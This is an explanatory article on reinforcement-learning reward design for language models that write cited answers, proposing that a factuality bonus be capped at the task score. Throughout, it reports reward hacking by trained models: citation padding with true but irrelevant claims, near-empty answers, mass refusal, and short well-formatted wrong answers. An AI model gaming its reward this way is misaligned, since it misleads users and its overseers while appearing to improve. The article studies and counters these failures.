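# Capping a factuality bonus by task quality in reinforcement learning rewards

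## How a model is trained on a task score and a factuality score

A language model that writes sourced answers has to answer the question and make only claims that its sources support. When developers train such a model by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries out answers and a program scores them, they often measure the two separately. The task score, T, measures how well an answer does what the prompt asked, and the factuality score, F, measures how far evidence supports the answer's claims. Both range from 0 to 1. Training needs a single number, the reward, so developers have to combine T and F, and the simplest way is to add them with weights. Another way is to cap the factuality bonus so that F counts only up to the value of T. Accurate citations then cannot raise a poor answer's reward above T.

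### Learning from a group of answers

The model writes several answers to each prompt, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer gets a reward. A training step then makes the model more likely to write answers with high rewards and less likely to write those with low ones. Nobody has to write an ideal answer for the model to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a question with a reference answer is enough, provided there is a dependable way to check against it.

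"High" here means high for that prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the common choice for this kind of training, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching a model mathematics. The older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to predict what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The result is the answer's advantage:

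advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the model writes four answers whose rewards average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25:

| Answer | Reward | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

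The update makes A much more likely and B slightly more likely, and pushes C and D the other way.

The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does shrinking every gap tenfold, to rewards of 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465. A tiny difference in reward can therefore affect training as much as a large one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related side effect, in which the advantages are large on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because the standard deviation is small. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small gaps stay small.

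The advantage also applies to the whole answer, so every word in answer A gets +1.4, including any sentence that contributed nothing. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how imprecise this is under a reward for supported sentences. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 75.5% of those that the model had written in its own words with real support. It would also do so for 58.8% of the empty sentences, which a checker would accept given only the question.

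### Where the task score comes from

When a question has a known answer, T can come from comparing the model's response with that answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) do this in three ways for ALCE, the benchmark for cited answers they introduce in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. For ambiguous questions with several short answers, they count how many of those answers appear word for word in the response. For list questions, they compare the model's list with a reference list and treat five correct entries as full coverage, because users often want only a few examples. For open "how" and "why" questions, a second model checks whether the response implies each of three short reference claims.

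A long report rarely has one right answer, so developers write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model, the judge, decide which criteria the answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had strong models draft 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a named pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets only the essential and important ones scores 1.7/2.9, or about 0.59.

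A judge can also grade the answer from 1 to 10 without the checklist, and the developers then rescale the grade to between 0 and 1. The checklist seems to help. Gunjal and colleagues tested trained models on 1,000 held-out health conversations. Models scored 23.9% when trained on grades from a judge with neither a reference answer nor the checklist, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had the checklist.

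Rubric scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a research agent with a formula in which criteria for bad behaviour subtract from the total, so the score can be negative. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the score between 0 and 1 by giving credit for each bad behaviour the answer avoids. Many rubrics also contain items on factual accuracy, so T and F can overlap.

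### How the factuality score is computed

F takes more work. The metric VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, shows the usual steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and writes out each checkable claim so that it stands on its own, with names in place of pronouns. It skips advice, opinion and fiction.
2. A program sends each claim to Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results. If the answer cites its own sources, a developer can have the program open those instead.
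3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported only if every part of it finds support.
4. The number of supported claims, divided by the number of all claims, is the score. Eight out of ten gives F = 0.8.

The published VeriScore combines this share with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims. Below, F refers only to the share.

"Unsupported" in step 3 covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. The second kind is far more common. When human annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found that the evidence supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the rest.

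The factuality score F can change a good deal depending on whether it is computed over claims, sentences or whole answers. If an answer has two sentences with five claims each, and one of the ten claims is unsupported, F is 0.9 when computed over claims. Pham and colleagues count sentences, and under the rule in *DeepFact* (2026) one unsupported claim makes its whole sentence unsupported, so F is 0.5. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer 1 if it has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise, so F is 0.

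None of the four steps tests whether a claim helps to answer the question. An earlier metric, SAFE, included a relevance check, but VeriScore omits it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues objected to the check because it also discarded many verifiable claims. Omitting it is reasonable in a factuality metric, but in a reward it allows citation padding, the addition of supported claims that do little or nothing to answer the question.

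Factuality metrics such as VeriScore were long too slow to use in training, because every sampled answer needs a score before the model can update. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and checks in parallel.

### Truth, support and citations

F measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a source gives the wrong founding date for a company and the answer repeats it with a citation, the claim is supported but false, which Wang and colleagues call factual hallucination. They use the term faithfulness hallucination for claims that lack support, such as a correct date with a link to an unrelated page. Searching the open web tests truth more closely than checking a handful of supplied passages, though it still depends on what the search returns.

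Developers usually compute two numbers for answers with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Precision is meant to catch indiscriminate citing. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives the extreme example of a response that cites every page on the internet for every statement, which would have high recall but low precision.

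In ALCE's version, a citation counts toward precision only if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it could not support the statement alone and the statement's other citations fully support it without that one. Suppose an answer makes four statements with five citations. Three statements are fully supported, but one of them has a second, irrelevant citation. The fourth statement cites a page that does not support it. Recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Despite its name, citation recall does not measure how much of the needed information the answer contains.

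*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines recall and precision into their harmonic mean, F1 (about 0.67 in this example). F1 makes up 60% of the paper's citation reward, and correct formatting makes up the other 40%.

### Why developers add a factuality score

When a model is rewarded only for its final answer, a correct answer earns the same credit whether or not the model invented statements in the reasoning that led to it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined search agents (models that query a search engine before answering) trained with this kind of reward. The agents' accuracy evidently revealed little about whether the retrieved text supported their reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, Search-R1 answered 43.3% of questions correctly, and a judge found its reasoning faithful to the retrieved text in 56.4% of cases. DeSA-7B answered 42.4%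 correctly, but its reasoning was faithful in only 16.0% of cases.

Comparisons between released models suggest the same thing, but they are weaker evidence because the models compared differ in more than the reward. Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, hallucinated 10 and 13 percentage points more than their non-reasoning counterparts on long-form questions. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports a similar gap on three other benchmarks.

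Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, keeping the model, prompts and judges fixed and changing only the reward. Training the small open model Qwen3-4B on rubric coverage alone raised coverage from 0.459 to 0.546. The share of answers with no unsupported sentence fell from 0.214 to 0.097, while the number of factual sentences per answer rose from 16 to 36. Training on support alone raised that share to 0.412 but lowered coverage to 0.334. A developer who wants to improve both coverage and support therefore has to include both in the reward.

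Models do not automatically cite their sources. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote fluent answers that clearly drew on the documents it had, but only 12 of 256 answers cited any of them.

### Ground-GRPO and later rewards

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, June 2025) describes Ground-GRPO, a compact example of a reward that combines a task score and a factuality score. The model receives a question with a set of documents and writes statements with citations. A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. A correct citation on that statement adds 0.5 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5. A statement without a correct answer earns nothing for its citation, even if the citation is correct. A correct statement with an incorrect citation therefore scores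 zero, the same as a wrong statement. The response also earns points for following the required format and loses the other rewards if it doesn't.

The first stage uses only 300 questions, all answerable from the documents. The second uses 3,000, including some that can't be answered from the documents, and adds a reward for refusal. The model receives up to 1 for declining an unanswerable question in roughly the expected words, and 0.5 for attempting an answerable one. It writes eight answers per question in both stages.

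Sim and colleagues evaluated the result with Trust-Score, an average of answer correctness, citation quality and appropriate refusal. The score rose by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 for models that do not. But for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, correctness on one of the three test sets fell from 62.50 to 51.25, and the overall score fell as a result.

Later designs mostly keep the two scores but differ in how they combine them. Many add them together. Wang and colleagues base half the reward on support and half on rubric coverage, and *GenProve* (2026) combines a score for content with one for the accuracy of source labels. Shao and colleagues supplement a rubric that changes during training with a separate citation reward. *REFACT* (2026) gives 80% of the weight to whether the answer is correct and whether the cited facts suffice to reach it. *Chaining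 the Evidence* (2026) is stricter and gives credit for citations only if the final answer is right.

In October 2026, Pham and colleagues calculated credit for each sentence instead of for the whole answer. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the sources support it. Each sentence is also compared with every other sentence in the group. Across their test settings, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported ones.

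### The plain sum

Without the extras, the additive rewards come down to one formula, the plain sum:

reward = (1 − w)T + wF

The weight w is the share of the reward that goes to factuality. With w = 0.3, an answer with T = 0.6 and F = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66.

Papers write their weights differently, so converting them to w takes some care. The half-and-half reward of Wang and colleagues has w = 0.5, with an F that is either 0 or 1. Li and Ng add answer correctness and average factuality without weights, but their factuality term runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of the correctness term. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 turns their sum into T + 2F − 1. The constant and the overall scale don't affect GRPO's advantage, so the group comparison is the same as with w = 2/3, rather than 0.5.

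The weight w also sets how much a gain in F counts relative to a gain in T. Raising F by 0.10 increases the reward as much as raising T by 0.10 × w/(1 − w), which is 0.10 when w is 0.5 and about 0.043 when w is 0.3. This ratio is the same for good and bad answers, so at any level of T a model can make up for a worse answer with better-supported claims.

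## How a poor answer earns a high score through citation padding

F is often easier to raise than T. A model with no information about a particular garden designer can still write, with good sources, that garden designers take account of the soil. This is a filler claim, which is true and supported but does not address the prompt. Citation padding is the addition of such claims, with their citations, to raise F. It doesn't require planning, because training reinforces any sampled answer whose filler happens to raise its score.

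### What padding is not

Padded answers cite real sources that support their claims, unlike answers with invented citations. In *Thomson*, a report on a model for legal, tax and news research, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave several models a research task and search tools. Every model sometimes answered without searching, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven web addresses, all invented, since the model had opened no pages. A factuality score that checks the cited links will usually expose the fake ones, but one that relies on its own web search, such as VeriScore, may miss them because a claim can be true even when its link is fake.

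In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) call it "citation hacking" when a search agent cites every document it retrieved so that it covers whatever evidence the question needs. This lengthens the list of sources without changing the claims, whereas padding adds claims.

A model can also raise F, the share of its claims that are supported, by saying very little, since an answer with only one claim gets a perfect score if that claim is correct. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce five training methods and found this problem with FAITH, which trains on short answers. Biographies from the FAITH-trained model averaged 3 words, against 274 from the untrained model. They contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, yet had the highest precision (F) of all the methods.

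Refusing to answer is the extreme case. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed reward of 0.05 for a refusal, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model without prior training on search examples ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. GRPO's scaling helps explain why such a small reward had this effect. When every attempted answer in a group is wrong, only the refusals score above zero, and their advantage is as large as if they had earned 0.5.

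Padding and near-silence call for opposite remedies. Paying for each additional supported claim discourages three-word biographies, but it also makes filler more profitable.

### How filler raises the supported share

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and its sources support six of them. The model can change F in several ways:

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | All claims | F |
|---|---|---|---|
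| None | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Add 10 trivial supported claims | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Add 30 trivial supported claims | 36 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Delete the 4 unsupported claims | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

In general, adding k supported claims to an answer with s supported claims out of n gives

F = (s + k) / (n + k)

The unsupported claims all remain, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Each additional filler claim raises the score by less than the one before.

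Deleting the four wrong claims would raise the score more than padding and would also improve the answer, but the model would have to identify them first. Padding doesn't require that, and the filler doesn't even have to be perfectly reliable. If a fraction p of the filler is supported, adding it moves F toward p, so padding helps whenever p is higher than the current F. Filler that meets this condition is easier to find when the original answer is poorly supported.

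Padding raises the reward as long as it lowers T only slightly. With w = 0.3, an original answer with T = 0.70 and F = 0.60 earns 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67. If padding raises F to 0.80 but makes the answer wordier, so that T drops to 0.65, the reward is 0.455 + 0.24 = 0.695, and the worse answer scores higher. Capping F at T would reduce the padded answer's reward to 0.65, below the original's 0.67. Without the cap, the padded answer stays ahead until T falls to about 0.61, or to 0.50 if w = 0.5. If the judge that sets T overlooks the extra sentences, padding doesn't lower T.

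### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem early in their work on factual reasoning. Their model answered the question of who Leon Wildes is by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

They then compared several rewards, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Each reward starts from precision, the number of supported claims divided by one more than the number of all claims. The extra one avoids division by zero and slightly favours longer answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, while ten out of ten score 0.91. Some versions add a detail term, which grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. Some add a relevance term, which is 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer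 and 0 otherwise.

For the evaluation, a stronger judge, GPT-4o, compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's on six sets of questions. A win rate of 50% means neither model's answers won more often overall.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
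| Precision + detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone cut the number of unsupported claims by more than half, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time.

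Padding shows most clearly in the next row. With a small reward for detail, the average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore supported, compared with about 70% of the model's claims without the detail term. Claims with such a high rate of support are likely to be easy ones. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Precision and detail both improved, but the win rate fell to 36.9%.

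The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, which is evidence for the plain sum. If the relevance term is treated as T, its weight of 0.1 against 1 for precision corresponds to a w of about 0.91, so even a small share of the reward for the task was enough to correct the drift. The term's all-or-nothing scoring helped, because winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten points of precision.

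The correction no longer worked when the detail weight was raised to 0.1. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, not far below the 0.1 for being the better answer. The model averaged 44.2 supported claims per answer, and its win rate dropped to 45.7%.

Matching answer lengths doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to prefer the answer with higher precision in each pair, using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Precision rose by 22.8 points, but the win rate was 37.8%. A model can raise precision by replacing useful claims with safe ones as well as by adding safe ones, though the low win rate could have other causes. Language models did all the scoring in these experiments, and no humans checked it.

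### Filler in a retrained model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the method of Chen and colleagues and with four other methods, then used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. For the methods that write long answers, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained filler, or roughly two in five. Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests.

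The worst cases came from a first run, which left out the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the factuality term. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84, and a request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced a biography of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. Biographies from this run had an average precision of 0.36, so the model could score far higher by saying it had no information and changing the subject than by trying to answer.

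Restoring the relevance term made no measurable difference. The judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, so the term contributed only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. In both runs, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims in the biography.

The retraining run establishes that this reward gives credit for filler when filler appears, but none of these results prove that the training caused the filler. In the retrained version of the method, 36% of biographies contained filler, which is at the low end of the range. When irrelevant claims no longer earned credit, precision on biographies fell by 6.8 points for the untrained model and only 4.1 for the trained one, although on the general requests the trained model lost more (15.3 points against 12.7). The run also covered about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small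 add-on to the model's weights, so padding had little time to increase.

The counts of filler are probably also too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

### Different answers with the same sum

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to adding the rewards together. With w = 0.5, an answer with T = 0.8 and F = 0.4 gets the same reward, 0.6, as one with T = 0.4 and F = 0.8, so training doesn't distinguish between them. If the second kind is easier to write, the model shifts toward writing it. Groups then contain few answers that do well on T, so the model learns little about the task from comparing answers within a group.

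Reward hacking usually means that a model raises its measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Yuan and colleagues describe a version in which every score can be sound but their sum still rewards the wrong behavior, whereas people often blame reward hacking on a faulty score.

In a mathematics experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on the equally weighted sum of three scores, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length scores together rose by about 0.70. The model was increasingly writing short, well-formatted wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three test sets ended at 37.5%, down from 55.9% before training.

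Adding the rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. When Yuan and colleagues kept the same equal weights but trained with PPO instead of GRPO, average accuracy was 54.3%, so GRPO evidently made the collapse much worse.

The same paper includes a citation experiment that comes closer to the sum of T and F. The questions come from two parts of the ALCE benchmark, ASQA (ambiguous questions) and ELI5 ("how" and "why" questions), and the model receives three retrieved passages with each question. T is ALCE's correctness score, and F is the F1 of citation recall and precision. T and F have equal weight. The table gives both on a scale of 0 to 100, with a third column for the adaptive weights that Yuan and colleagues propose as a remedy.

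| Model and questions | Before training (T / F) | Plain sum (T / F) | Adaptive weights (T / F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 23.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 65.3 / 77.0 |

On ASQA, training on the plain sum of T and F improved both scores for both models, so this reward does not always reduce task quality. On ELI5, F rose and T fell for both models. Llama's average of the two scores rose from 30.3 to 43.3 even though its answers covered about a third less of the reference claims, so a developer who looked only at the average would have counted the training as a success.

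The two sets of questions may give different results because they need different kinds of answers, though the experiment did not test this. ASQA answers are short and often appear word for word in the passages, so a sentence copied closely from the right passage can raise both scores. An ELI5 answer has to put an explanation together, and well-cited sentences are only part of that.

In one example of a high F with a low T, the retrieved evidence contained the answer to the question, the name Rob Davies. The model cited the right document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name. This is less blatant than the garden design example because the source and subject are both relevant, so the response would pass a check on whether the model cites relevant documents.

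### Adaptive weights

The remedy, which Yuan and colleagues call Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, changes the weights during training. At each update it multiplies three factors for every score:

weight ∝ shortfall × volatility × stagnation

Shortfall is large when the score's recent average is below the average of all the scores. Volatility is large when the score varies a lot relative to its own average. Stagnation is large when the score has stopped improving or started to fall. The method then rescales the products so that the average weight stays at 1.

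Suppose T averages 0.2 and F averages 0.7. With the paper's ELI5 settings, the shortfall factor alone would reduce w from 0.5 to about 0.03, so nearly all the reward would depend on the task.

In mathematics, the adaptive weights raised average accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights. A fixed weighting that counted accuracy twice as much as each of the other two scores reached only 45.9%, so the gain did not come simply from giving accuracy more weight. The adaptive weights also lowered the share of answers in the required format from 94.4% to 70.2%.

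On the citation questions, T and F were both higher than under the plain sum in all four comparisons. The size of the gains is uncertain, because the main results come from single training runs and each set of questions had 200 test items or fewer. For Llama on ELI5, T tripled from its starting value to 65.3, while for Qwen it rose by little more than one point. Only repeated runs would show how much of Llama's increase is real.

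Adaptive weighting gives every answer in a batch the same factuality weight w, so the reward at any given step is still a plain sum, and a padded answer still scores higher than an unpadded one with the same task quality T. Lowering w reduces how much task quality the model can trade away for padding, but padding still raises the reward.

### Defences inside the factuality score

Another approach is to keep the sum but make F harder to raise with filler. Zhang and colleagues do this with a redundancy penalty, to discourage agents from citing everything. A judge gives a coverage score from 0 to 1 for how much of the necessary evidence the cited documents contain, and a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations. After rescaling each part within the group, they weight coverage by 3, the score for answering correctly or refusing by 2, and the penalty by −1.

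However, the penalty applies to documents, not to the claims that make up padding. Filler from a document the answer needs anyway adds nothing to the list of citations, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. The description of the Department of Trade and Industry would have gone unpenalized for this reason.

A limit on the number of citations is simpler, since it needs no judge. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each reasoning step. Its parsimony term gives full marks to a step that cites up to three cells, and the mark then falls linearly to zero at eight. Without the term, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. Another model's score for how well the steps were supported also fell, from 0.977 to 0.952 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.899 for Llama 8B.

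An answer with few citations can still have poor ones. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed the reward for support and kept the rest, the models still cited few cells, and the cells existed in the table, but the support score fell to 0.117 for Qwen and 0.031 for Llama. They described the citations as "essentially random".

The limit also applies to each step separately, so ten filler steps with one cell each would all get full marks. This weakness did not show in the experiment because the trained models wrote less, and some ended up with a single step per answer. A long report, where the reward favours detail, would be a harder test.

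A response can also gain supported claims by repeating itself. In one biography, VeriScore gave separate credit to the claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and "an community leader". A diversity score, which rewards claims or sources that differ from one another, would remove the duplicate credit. It would not fix the garden designers example, because the statements about soil, climate and appearance are all different. It might even encourage the model to stray further from the question.

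The closest evidence on diversity comes from mathematical reasoning. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), a bonus for varied solutions made responses much longer and sharply lowered test results when it was given to all answers or only to wrong ones. Giving it only to correct answers, which made it depend on the task score, limited both effects.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in building relevance into precision itself. Its method divides the answer into units of about a sentence and counts a unit only if it is both correct and necessary. A judge matches the units to the items of a rubric to decide which are necessary. Each item has one point of credit, split equally among the units that match it, so four sentences that match the same item get a quarter of a point each. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches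 a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer.

This makes padding lower the score instead of raising it. If all six supported claims in the earlier example are necessary, precision is 6/10. Adding ten supported filler claims keeps the numerator at 6 but raises the denominator to 20, so precision falls to 0.3, while the ordinary supported share would rise to 0.8.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward that combines this precision with rubric coverage, and compared it with a reward for coverage alone. Coverage stayed about the same and answers became much shorter. On a set of medical questions, a judge preferred the model trained with the combined reward to the untrained model 68.0% of the time, against 10.6% for the model trained on coverage alone. On HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations, the figures were 74.1% and 22.1%. The coverage-only reward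 had no factuality term, so these results don't show how much the necessity test adds to a plain sum of T and F.

Necessity is hard to judge reliably. Ryu and colleagues found that candidate judges agreed only moderately with stronger models about which units were necessary, and agreed better about which were correct. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a hand check of relevance labels found that almost half of the claims labelled irrelevant were relevant. A reward built on such labels would teach a model to leave out useful material along with the filler. Necessity here also depends on the rubric, so a helpful warning that the rubric's author didn't think of lowers precision just as an irrelevant fact would.

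## The capped bonus and what it guarantees

Adaptive weights change w, and relevance checks change F. The cap leaves w, T and F as they are and changes how they combine:

capped reward = (1 − w)T + w·min(T, F)

Here min(T, F) is the smaller of the two scores. F counts in full up to T, and anything above T adds nothing to the reward. An answer with T = 0.6 and F = 0.9 gets the same reward as one with T = 0.6 and F = 0.6.

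*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, argues for changing the formula instead of the weights. The agent it describes learned to collect points for good behaviour without getting more answers right, and by step 1302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The collection attributes this to each component adding to the reward independently of the others, so re-tuning the weights only changes where the problem appears. This claim is slightly too strong for T and F, because a lower w does limit the trade between them, though lowering w also reduces the incentive to be factual.

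No published training run appears to use exactly the capped reward. The properties below follow from the formula and hold for any answer whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

### A bonus that works as a penalty

If F is at least T, the smaller score is T, and the reward is (1 − w)T + wT = T. If F is below T, the smaller score is F, and the reward is the plain sum. The capped reward is therefore the lower of T and the plain sum.

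It can also be written as a deduction. The smaller of T and F equals T minus the amount by which F lags behind T, or T itself if F doesn't lag. Substituting this into the formula gives

capped reward = T − w·max(0, T − F)

Every answer therefore starts from its task score and loses w times the lag, so the capped bonus acts as a penalty for factuality that falls below task quality. With w = 0.3, T = 0.8 and F = 0.6, the lag is 0.2, the deduction is 0.06 and the reward is 0.74.

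The deduction is never negative, so the reward never exceeds T. It is largest when F is 0, where it equals wT, so the reward never falls below (1 − w)T:

(1 − w)T ≤ capped reward ≤ T

At w = 0.3, an answer with T = 0.5 receives a reward between 0.35 and 0.50, however good or bad its citations are. The plain sum has the same minimum but can reach 0.65.

Decision analysts, who study choices with several criteria, use formulas of this kind. *BACQ* (2024), a method for comparing quantum computers, combines scores with a version of the Choquet integral, which adds terms such as the minimum of two scores to a weighted sum. The capped reward is a special case with weight 1 − w on T, weight w on the minimum of T and F, and no weight on F alone. *BACQ* describes the minimum terms as complementarity, because a minimum is high only when both scores are high. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation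 of interval scales* (2008) notes that such formulas can also represent a veto. Only T has a veto in the capped reward, because the reward is 0 when T = 0 but is still (1 − w)T when F = 0.

However, an answer can avoid the deduction without being accurate. One with T = 0.6 and F = 0.6 gets its full 0.60 even though two in five of its claims lack support. At T = 0.8, raising F from 0.8 to 1.0 adds nothing to the reward, whereas it would add 0.06 under the plain sum. Readers would presumably prefer the fully supported answer, but the cap removes the incentive to write it.

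### Four answers at w = 0.3

The table compares the two rewards on four invented answers. The last two columns show the advantages if the four formed one GRPO group.

| Answer | T | F | Plain sum | Capped reward | Advantage, plain | Advantage, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and poor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Middling and thinly sourced | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
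| Sound and supported | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Impressive and unsupported | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Only the padded answer's reward changes. It falls from 0.44 to 0.20, which moves the answer from third place to last.

In this group, training would discourage the padded answer under either reward, because two much stronger answers raise the average. The choice of reward matters more on hard prompts, such as requests for biographies of obscure people, where the model may write nothing better than the padded and middling answers. If the group contained only those two answers, the plain sum would give the padded one an advantage of +1 and the middling one −1, while the capped reward would reverse the signs.

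The impressive but unsupported answer scores 0.63 with or without the cap, but the cap changes which answers it beats. A modest, fully supported answer with T = 0.6 and F = 1.0 scores 0.72 under the plain sum and outranks it. Under the cap, the modest answer scores 0.60 and loses. The cap lowers the reward for every answer whose factuality exceeds its task score, including careful answers with no padding. A small w makes the unsupported answer even harder to beat.

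### How far a worse answer can climb

Suppose one answer has a higher task score than another. The worse answer's reward is at most its own T, and the better answer's reward is at least (1 − w) times its T. The worse answer can therefore outrank the better one only if

T of the worse answer > (1 − w) × T of the better answer

At w = 0.3, an answer must score above 0.56 on the task to outrank one that scores 0.80. Even then, it can do so only if the better answer's F is below its T. Otherwise, the better answer's reward equals its T, and no worse answer can outrank it.

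Under the plain sum, the answer with the lower T gets the higher reward whenever the gap in T is smaller than w/(1 − w) times its lead in F. Since that lead can be as large as 1, an answer can score almost w/(1 − w) lower on T and still get the higher reward.

| w | Plain sum: largest gap in T | Capped reward: share of the better answer's T that the worse one must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 90% |
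| 0.3 | 0.43 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.7 | no limit | 30% |

The two rewards differ most on weak answers. With w = 0.3, an uncited answer with T = 0.4 gets 0.28 from both. An answer that does nothing for the task but has flawless citations gets 0.30 from the plain sum, more than the uncited answer, but 0 from the capped reward.

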